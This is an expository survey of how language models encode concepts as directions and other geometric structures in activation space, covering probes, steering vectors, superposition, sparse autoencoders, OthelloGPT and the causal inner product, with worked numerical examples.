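# The geometry of learned concepts in neural networks as research for mathematicians and statisticians

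## Activations, concepts and the mathematics used to describe them

A language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Between the text and the probabilities, the program handles only lists of numbers. Each stage of the program, called a layer, computes one list, called an activation, for each word of the input. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper and three specify a point in a room, an activation of 4,096 numbers specifies a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same algebra applies to it. The space containing a layer's activations is called its activation space.

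Researchers ask where activations fall in this space. A concept is any property of text that can vary, such as its language, the gender of the person it describes or the month it mentions. A feature is the part of an activation that encodes a concept. In the simplest proposal, a concept corresponds to a direction. For example, moving an activation one way along a direction might make the text it represents more French, and moving it the other way might make the text more English. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions, and it has several versions that are not equivalent. Other proposals involve polytopes, circles and curved surfaces.

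Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that developers and users keep discovering behaviours, some of them harmful, years after a model is trained. People concerned with AI safety therefore want to understand how models work internally. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, Bau (2024) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic who hope for a complete list of a model's features, which would be a tool for gaining confidence that the model will never deliberately deceive.

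### From a sentence to a prediction

Take the unfinished sentence "She is the". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; here each word is one token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what follows in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table it learned during training. Each layer then makes two changes to the vector at each position. The attention step computes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the earlier ones, so that information about "She" can reach the position of "the". The feed-forward step works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second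 matrix. The layer adds both results to what was there before:

h(new) = h(old) + attention update + feed-forward update.

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model built on the widely used Llama design, with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Attention at each position cannot use later positions, so only the last position draws on the whole text, and the model makes its prediction from that position.

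After the last layer the model rescales the vector at the last position. The result is the context vector, written λ(x), where x stands for the text so far. The model also holds one unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, which stays the same whatever the text. To score a word, the model multiplies the matching coordinates of λ(x) and γ(y) and adds up the products. It then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. This is the softmax rule, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write as

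P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". (They call λ(x) an embedding vector.) Suppose that the space has two dimensions, that the vocabulary has three words, and that λ("She is the") = (2, 1).

| Next word y | γ(y) | Score λ·γ(y) | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.1 | 84.4% |
| king | (1, −1) | 1 | 2.7 | 11.4% |
| table | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 | 4.2% |

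The odds of "queen" against "king" depend only on the difference of their vectors, (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). The product of this difference with the context vector is 2, so the odds are e², or about 7.4, which is the ratio of 84.4 to 11.4. The word "table" does not affect that ratio. In this small model, gender lies along the second axis. Much of the theory in later sections builds on this calculation.

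The softmax rule applies only to the last layer. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied earlier layers in eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. When they applied the final scoring step directly to activations from these layers, it recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the computation. They then trained an affine map for each layer to convert its activations into the form the final step needs. With these maps, the model's eventual top word already ranked first at about 20% of positions after the first layer, and at 35% about a fifth of the way through. So the early layers already contain information about the final prediction, but in different coordinates. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accordingly object when researchers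 cite theorems about the last layer to justify experiments on the middle layers, which provide most of the clearest experimental evidence.

### From word arithmetic to superposition

The idea that a network spreads each concept over many numbers is older than language models. Bau traces it to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for it against the view that each neuron, or unit of a network, stands for a single concept. Its best-known geometric illustration dates from 2013. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained simple networks at Google to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and kept the vectors the networks learned. Earlier work had shown that the vector for "King", minus the one for "Man", plus the one for "Woman", is closest to the vector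 for "Queen". The Google group built a test of such analogies, with 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, and accepted only the exact word as an answer. Their skip-gram network, with vectors of 640 numbers, answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions correctly, compared with 9% and 36% for an older type of network.

The test somewhat overstates how well the vectors capture analogies. The search for the nearest word excludes the three words in the question, any of which might otherwise have been the nearest. Scores also depend on the questions. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separated two properties that the score combines. One is whether countries sit in one region and capitals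 in another. If they do, the step from France to London points roughly the same way as the step from China to Ottawa, though neither pair is correct. The other is whether there is a regular relation that matches France with Paris and China with Beijing. They concluded that the standard test is flawed, but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regularities.

A word vector is the same in every sentence, whereas an activation changes with the text around it. To look for concepts in activations, researchers train probes, which are simple models, usually linear, that predict a concept from an activation. To probe for language, for example, a researcher runs the network on French and English texts, collects the activations h at one layer, and fits a list of weights w and a threshold b so that w·h + b is positive for French and negative for English. This is a regression with activations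 as data, and it has the usual weaknesses of one. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts are mostly about men, the probe can pick up gender along with language. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello, in which linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with 62 to 75% accuracy, but "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%. A successful linear probe shows that the information is available in linear form, but not whether later layers use it.

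Steering addresses that last question directly. A researcher adds a vector to an activation during a run and observes how the output changes. In the three-word model above, adding (0, −2) to the context vector gives (2, −1), which swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" and leaves "table" at 4.2%. Researchers did something similar in a full-size model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). They found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it shifted the model's text towards the subject of the bridge. Researchers usually find a steering vector by comparing activations from texts with and without the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a vector found from a limited sample may also contain properties that happen to occur alongside the intended one.

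Even with perfect samples, some interference would remain, because a model presumably has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Its small network compresses n features x into m numbers, h = Wx, and estimates the features by computing Wᵀh + b and replacing negative results with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%,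 it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 in each of its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 and replacing negative results with zero removes these false signals. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, it registers at 0.62, and a false signal remains after the subtraction. This happens less often when features are rarer. This kind of storage is called superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes intermediate cases, where directions already overlap but the network still drops some features. A section below covers the mathematical question of how many concepts can share a space in this way. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks.

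If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Researchers do this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to approximate each activation as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the directions d are the same for all activations and most of the coefficients z are zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained such networks with 73,728 directions for a model whose activations have 2,304 numbers. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, some often and some very rarely. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions,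 nearly all of them frequent ones, and the best found 43%. On real models, autoencoders with parts held at or near random values did almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures (for example, 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of the directions). *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) adds that simpler linear methods often do better in practice. A direction from a sparse autoencoder may therefore correspond to a concept, but further evidence is needed to show that it does.

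The superposition work of 2022 also popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". Lee and colleagues used Google Scholar to count papers containing the phrase. They found five up to the end of 2022, the earliest a 1976 psychology paper on an unrelated subject, then 11 new ones in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The counts leave out earlier work on linear structure that used other names. Many of the recent papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and do not test it.

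### The mathematical vocabulary

An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors u and v and returns a number ⟨u, v⟩. It defines the length of u as the square root of ⟨u, u⟩, and the cosine of the angle between u and v as ⟨u, v⟩ divided by the product of their lengths. When ⟨u, v⟩ is zero, the vectors are orthogonal. The standard inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. More generally, uᵀMv is an inner product whenever the matrix M is symmetric and uᵀMu is positive for every non-zero u, and the angles between vectors depend on the choice of M.

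The dual space of a vector space is the set of linear functions from its vectors to numbers. A context vector λ(x) is such a function, since it maps a word's vector γ(y) to a score. Strictly speaking, λ(x) and γ(y) therefore belong to different spaces, and computing a score requires no notion of angle. Comparing two words with each other, or converting a direction among words into a direction among contexts, does require an inner product.

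A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across a set of points. It shows whether the cloud of points is round, stretched or nearly flat, and in which directions. Park and colleagues compute this matrix over the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, which has roughly 32,000 tokens, and derive an inner product from it.

The convex hull of a collection of points is the set of all their weighted averages, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The hull of finitely many points is a polytope. If every point in the hull has exactly one set of weights, as in a line segment, a triangle or a tetrahedron, the polytope is a simplex. The three probabilities in the table above are weights of this kind, so each prediction over three words is a point in a triangle.

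A metric space is a set with a distance between any two members. The distance is zero only from a member to itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third member never makes it shorter. The months form a metric space if the distance between two months is the fewest steps between them around the year, which puts December next to January. A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, such as a circle or the surface of a globe. A feature's representation manifold is the curve or surface it traces in activation space as its concept takes different values. The points of a manifold can also be more complicated objects, and on a Grassmann manifold each point is a whole subspace. Lombardo and colleagues treat the directions that matter most for prediction at each layer as one point on a Grassmann manifold and follow its path from layer to layer.

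### A point cloud with unknown coordinates

A language model gives statisticians an unusual kind of data. A million texts yield a million points in several thousand dimensions, free of measurement error, but nobody knows what the axes mean. In the residual stream, the axes probably mean nothing in particular, because Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

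There is even more freedom at the last layer. Park and colleagues show that one can multiply all word vectors by any invertible matrix and adjust the context vectors to compensate, leaving every probability unchanged. In the three-word example, suppose we double the second coordinate of each word vector and halve that of the context vector. "Queen" becomes (1, 2), "king" becomes (1, −2), the context becomes (2, ½), and the scores are still 3, 1 and 0. But the angle between "queen" and "king" has gone from 90 degrees to about 127. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. This is a problem of identifiability, which concerns whether training and data fix a quantity or leave it free to change without changing the model's outputs. The concepts are also latent variables, which no one observes directly and researchers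 have to infer from the cloud. Statisticians have long faced the same trouble with rotations in factor analysis. Under every such change of coordinates, parallel lines stay parallel and a triangle remains a triangle, but lengths and angles have no fixed value until someone gives a reason for choosing a particular inner product.

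## What it means for a concept to be a direction

In the oldest version of the linear representation hypothesis, the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and the vectors for all other pairs of this kind point the same way. This version can be stated using only parallelism, without lengths or angles. Park and colleagues call it the subspace notion because the difference vectors all lie along one line through the origin. They distinguish it from two other claims that are also called the linear representation hypothesis. Under the measurement notion, a linear probe can predict the concept from an activation. Under the intervention notion, adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts unchanged.

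In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on this work, Victor Veitch says that the three notions have no obvious connection. For example, a successful probe does not guarantee successful steering. Veitch had set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true, but soon switched to asking what it meant.

### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. They consider only concepts with two values and order the values, so male⇒female is the reverse of female⇒male. Each concept has a set of counterfactual pairs of words, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

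Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian do not, because no output can be both the French and the Russian version of a word.

A concept can have a direction among the word vectors γ, among the context vectors λ, or both. Among the words, a vector γ̄(W) is the unembedding representation of W if every counterfactual pair satisfies

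γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄(W), with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the step from "king" to "queen" may be longer than the step from "man" to "woman". Analogy arithmetic is stricter because it requires the two steps to be equal.

For contexts, the definition uses pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Changing the first text to the second raises the odds of a female word but leaves the odds unchanged for every causally separable concept, such as language. If, for every such pair, the difference between the two context vectors is a positive multiple of the same vector λ̄(W), then λ̄(W) is the embedding representation of the concept W.

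### From the softmax to probes and steering

The measurement theorem generalises the calculation for "queen" and "king" in the previous section. The total over the vocabulary cancels from the odds, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))) = α λ(x)·γ̄(W).

The second equality is the definition of γ̄(W). So if the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are a weighted sum of the coordinates of the context vector, with weights given by γ̄(W). The same weights work for "roi" and "reine", up to the factor α. In effect, γ̄(W) is a linear probe that needs no training on texts, so it cannot pick up accidental correlations between gender and language in a sample.

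The intervention theorem describes the effect of adding c λ̄(W) to the context vector. By the formula above, the log-odds within a pair for W change by αc λ̄(W)·γ̄(W), and those within a pair for a causally separable concept Z change by αc λ̄(W)·γ̄(Z). The texts that define λ̄(W) differ in their odds for W but agree in their odds for every such Z, so the first product is positive and the second is zero. Adding λ̄(W) therefore makes W more likely and does not affect the concepts causally separable from it.

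The three-word model of the previous section shows why the two kinds of direction differ. Keep "king" at (1, −1) and "queen" at (1, 1), and add "roi" at (2, 0) and "reine" at (2, 2). The gender step is (0, 2) in both languages, and the language step is (1, 1) for both genders. Suppose we try to make the output female by adding (0, 1), which points along the gender step. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by 2, but those of "roi" against "king" also rise by 1, so the output becomes more French. Adding (−1, 1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by the same 2 and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. The steering vector that changes gender without changing language is therefore not a multiple of the gender step. Park and colleagues show that the two directions match under a specially chosen inner product, the causal inner product.

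Both theorems assume that a concept has a direction and don't show that any concept does. The softmax rule would still hold if the vectors from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" pointed in unrelated directions, but each pair would then need its own weights.

### The experiment on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested whether concepts have directions by examining 27 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Most were grammatical, such as present to past ("accept", "accepted") or singular to plural ("album", "albums"). The rest included male to female, country to capital, four pairs of languages, and common words to rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. Both words in a pair had to be single tokens, which excluded "princess" because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some noise remained, since the French word "est", for example, is also the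 first token of "estuary".

The researchers estimated a concept's direction as the average difference over its pairs, then measured the component of each pair's difference along that direction, leaving that pair out of the average. This matters when there are few pairs. Eleven orthogonal differences of equal length each have a cosine of 0.30 with their average, only because the average includes them. For comparison, they made the same measurement on the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was "thing to part", which had 13 pairs, such as "bus" and "seats".

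Random pairs are a rather weak baseline, though. Mismatched pairs, such as each country with some other country's capital, would have made a harder comparison, because they might also line up with the average. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar raised the same objection to analogy tests. The result supports a common direction for each concept, but it does not show that the differences are close to parallel.

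The measurement test is more convincing because the direction came from one kind of data and the test from another. The researchers computed the French⇒Spanish direction from 35 word pairs, such as "année" and "año", then took its dot product with the context vectors of a few hundred passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. As the theorem predicts, the dot products were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male⇒female direction did not distinguish the two languages.

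The intervention test required embedding representations, which they computed from the word directions using the causal inner product because texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. They had ChatGPT-4 write contexts that "king" would naturally follow, such as "Long live the", and kept 15 for which Llama 2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. Adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king". The table gives the most likely next word in three of the contexts as the added vector gets stronger.

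| Strength | "Long live the" | "The prince matured and eventually became the" | "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | king | king |
| 0.1 | Queen | king | king |
| 0.2 | queen | em (as in "emperor") | her |
| 0.3 | queen | queen | woman |
| 0.4 | queen | queen | woman |

At strength 0.4, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women", and "king" was no longer among them. In the third context, "queen" never ranked higher than second. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the odds within each pair but does not determine which of the 32,000 tokens is most likely.

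### Before the last layer

The derivation depends on the scores being linear in the context vector. For an activation h from an earlier layer, the remaining layers apply some non-linear function F, so the log-odds are F(h)·(γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))). Adding the same vector to two activations can then change the log-odds by different amounts, or even in opposite directions. Park and colleagues say they do not address earlier layers.

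Most of the experiments, however, concern the middle layers, where no theorem predicts linear structure. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and steering for six traits, including hallucination and refusal, worked best at layer 15. For sentiment and toxicity, both methods also worked best in the middle layers and got worse towards the end. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear structure is clearest there. They give a short argument that connects probing and steering at any layer. If h·v measures a feature, then adding αv to h raises the measurement by α times the squared length of v. The argument is correct, but it concerns only the probe's reading, and the model's output might not change at all.

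Several experiments from 2026 suggest that being able to read a concept from these layers does not guarantee being able to steer it there. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary linear probes with probes confined to the directions that most affect the rest of the computation. The restriction lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and made steering with the probe's direction much more effective. An ordinary probe seems to put some of its weight on directions to which the later layers barely respond. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a case in the middle of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B where steering had no effect. A non-linear probe could read all five families of factual concepts there, with scores above 0.7, but a measure of their alignment with the model's output was zero.

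Steering can also work when the answer can't be read from the model's unsteered activations. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged the activations from 15 prompts containing worked examples, subtracted the average from 15 prompts without examples, and added the result to the activation for a new question. Nadaf also applied the model's final scoring step to the unsteered activations at every layer, counting the answer as readable if it was among the top ten words. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. In only 3, the answer was readable but steering failed. A small non-linear probe found the missing information in 5 of the 10.

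"Worked" and "readable" both mean an accuracy above 10%, which is a low threshold. More importantly, the added vector presumably encodes the task ("give the opposite") while the scoring step tests for the answer, so the two methods may involve different concepts. Nadaf's results show that a vector can steer a model without resembling the words it leads to, but they are weaker evidence that a single concept has one direction for reading and another for steering.

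*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) also sets out in detail a mathematical reason to distinguish steering vectors from probes. In the terms of the previous section, a steering vector belongs to activation space and a probe to its dual space, so a change of coordinates affects them differently. Suppose a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), and we double the second coordinate of every activation. The steering vector must become (1, 2) to have the same effect, while the probe's weights must become (1, ½) to give the same readings, so the two were equal only in the original coordinates.

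Yao and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A single study can switch between them. Their example is a paper by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models refuse requests, which reported a single "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations, where the vector's length matters, and also removed each activation's component along the vector, where it does not. Both interventions worked, and the paper presented both as evidence for the same claim.

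### Othello and the choice of concept

Whether researchers find a direction also depends on which concept they test. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any line of the opponent's discs that they enclose. OthelloGPT, a small transformer with 8 layers and 512 dimensions, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the network, reported that non-linear probes could reconstruct the board from the network's activations but that linear probes did poorly, so the board looked like a clear case of a concept without a direction.

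Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty. Linear probes never got above 75% with the old labels. With the new ones, they scored 90.9% on the earliest activations and 99% after four layers. Guessing the most common state of each square scored 61.8%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

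A little algebra shows how both results can be true of the same network. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when mt = 1. Suppose the network stores m and t along two directions. A linear probe for colour then computes am + bt + c for constants a, b and c, and this should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the probe's values in these two cases add up to 2c. It is white when (m, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those two values also add up to 2c. To get all four cases right, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, and the non-linear probes reached 98.7% on colour.

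Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they added vectors to the activations to turn "yours" into "mine" or the reverse on a chosen square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the added vectors and 0.10 with them. An earlier method, which edited activations step by step with a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. So in OthelloGPT, the same directions can be used to read the state of a square and to change the network's predictions. This holds well before the last layer, though the researchers had to add the vectors at enough layers to change the predictions.

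This success makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because when a linear probe fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and contains a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this unit a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. If any property may count as a concept, the hypothesis becomes trivial, because every direction in activation space represents at least the property of having a large component along it.

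### The strong and the weak version

The usual distinction between weak and strong versions of the hypothesis comes from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong version all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. The difference matters for AI safety, because a plan to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe would miss anything that is not a direction. Smith's example is a chess program that selects one move over another after a long search through possible continuations. The search identifies the better move, but there may be no place inside the program that represents why it is better.

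Lee and colleagues state the strong version without "the vast majority", so a single feature that isn't a direction refutes it. They consider it refuted because researchers have found days of the week and months arranged in circles. Smith's version is less vulnerable to such examples. Refuting it would require estimating what share of a network's features are directions, and nobody has a complete list of the features of any large model.

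Circles may also be less of a problem than they seem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the people behind the superposition work, acknowledges that its definition of a linear representation conflated two claims. The first was that each feature is one-dimensional, and the second was that features behave linearly. Under the second claim, a network represents several features by adding their vectors, and the length of each vector represents that feature's intensity. A circle of months contradicts the first claim but can satisfy the second, since the network can still add a point on the circle to other features and scale it up or down. Olah considers the second claim much more important, and says that if it failed, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board". Lee and colleagues cite a finding that may be a counterexample, though it comes from an older type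 of network, not a transformer. That network stores a token's position in concentric shells. If a vector's length encodes position, it cannot also encode intensity.

The weak version has the opposite problem. As Lee and colleagues point out, no counterexample can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". A favourable result for one feature also does not establish the same for other features or other models, which may have different training data and designs.

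### Claims that can fail

Lee and colleagues therefore propose that anyone making such a claim first specify the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. The feature is linearly represented if a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question, which one can test by specifying a change to the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In OthelloGPT, for example, using the activations after four layers, 1,000 held-out games and a tolerance of 5%, "mine or yours" is linearly represented, with an error of 1%, but "black or white" is not, with an error of 25%.

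The scheme leaves the tolerance open, and a generous one lets almost anything pass. It also doesn't require a baseline, so a feature that a probe could read directly from the input words, such as the language of the text, might pass even in an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues did run this check, and probes on a randomly initialised copy of OthelloGPT scored only 34 to 37%.

Statisticians might prefer to test a null hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found few papers that do so, and they see a difficulty with the approach. The null hypothesis must specify what activations would look like without linear structure, and there is no agreed answer. If we reject the hypothesis that activations follow a normal distribution, for instance, we learn little about whether concepts are directions.

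What remains of the weak version is the claim that some features are directions. One good example, such as OthelloGPT's board, is enough to establish this, but it gives no reason to expect a direction for an untested concept. It therefore cannot justify relying on, say, a linear probe for deception in a new model. A more useful hypothesis would predict which concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues cite one candidate, from work by Merullo and others on GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Relations between words that often occur together in the training text, such as country and capital, tended to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, did not. It is still unknown whether frequency is the cause.

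## Which angles and distances in activation space are meaningful

Researchers often compute the cosine of the angle between two concept directions and treat it as a measure of how closely the concepts are related. At the last layer, training does not fix this number, because changing the coordinates of words and contexts together leaves every prediction the same, as the first section noted. In general, we can replace every word vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β is any fixed vector, and every context vector λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns exchanged. The score of each word becomes

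(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ·γ(y) + λ·(A⁻¹β).

A and its inverse have cancelled in the first term. The second term is the same for every word, so it multiplies every exponential in the softmax rule by the same factor. Dividing by the total removes this factor, so all probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of the four words in the table below and the context vector is (2, 1). The male-to-female step is (1, 0) in both languages, and the English-to-French step is (0, 1) for both genders, so the two directions are perpendicular. Let A be the shear that fixes (1, 0) and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). The context vector becomes (2, −1).

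| Word | γ before | γ after | Score, before and after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3.2% |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 23.7% |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 8.7% |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 64.4% |

After the shear, the gender step is still (1, 0) and the language step becomes (1, 1). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.71, but the model makes the same predictions in every context. Someone who saw only the sheared version might conclude that being French and being female are related concepts.

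Earlier proofs show that the freedom is usually no greater than this, and *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on them. Suppose two models of the same dimension give identical probabilities for every text. If the context vectors of one model span the whole space, and so do the differences between its word vectors, then the two models differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift. When this condition fails, part of a context vector may not affect any prediction, and two equivalent models can differ in that part in any way, including non-linearly. *All or None* shows that the part that does affect predictions is still fixed up to an invertible matrix, even for models of different dimensions.

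They also show that, within the part of activation space that affects predictions, a model's predictions determine whether two directions are parallel. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional across all contexts. Predictions do not determine the cosine between directions that are not parallel. The theorem requires exactly equal predictions, which two separately trained models will not have in practice.

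### The causal inner product

Angles in activation space are meaningful only if there is a reason to prefer one inner product. Park and colleagues argue that causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. They define a causal inner product as any inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv under which the word directions γ̄(W) and γ̄(Z) are orthogonal whenever W and Z are causally separable.

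Such an inner product also turns probes into steering vectors. As the previous section showed, a steering vector for W must have a positive dot product with γ̄(W) and a zero dot product with γ̄(Z) for every separable Z. The vector Mγ̄(W) meets both conditions, because its dot product with γ̄(W) is ⟨γ̄(W), γ̄(W)⟩, which is positive, and its dot product with γ̄(Z) is ⟨γ̄(W), γ̄(Z)⟩, which is zero by definition. If there are enough separable concepts to fill the space, this is the only such direction, so λ̄(W) = Mγ̄(W) up to a positive factor. After a suitable change of coordinates, the probe and the steering vector for each concept are the same vector.

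We still need to find M. Solving for an inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular would require estimating thousands of directions, which would take far more word pairs than anyone has. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we draw a word uniformly at random from the list of tokens and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, if γ is the vector of such a random word, then λ̄(W)·γ and λ̄(Z)·γ are independent for separable W and Z, though the proof only uses the fact that they are uncorrelated. We must draw the word from the vocabulary and not from ordinary text, where French passages might well be mostly about men.

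Suppose there are d concepts, as many as the space has dimensions, that are all separable from one another and whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length 1 under the causal inner product, and let G be the matrix with these directions as its columns. Since the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, GᵀMG is the identity matrix, which gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The steering vectors are the columns of MG. Because they give uncorrelated readings across the vocabulary, (MG)ᵀ Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix, which we can write as D⁻¹. Substituting for M gives

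Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. The causal inner product is then

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

The corresponding length is the Mahalanobis distance. In the four-word example, the covariance matrix before the shear is ¼ times the identity, so the new inner product gives the same angles as the ordinary one. After the shear, the covariance matrix has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ¼), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). The product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) under this inverse is 4 − 4 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal again. The same is true for every A, because the covariance matrix changes along with the words. For the four words in the previous section, the formula also turns the gender step (0, 2) into (−2, 2), a multiple of the steering vector (−1, 1) that changed gender without changing language.

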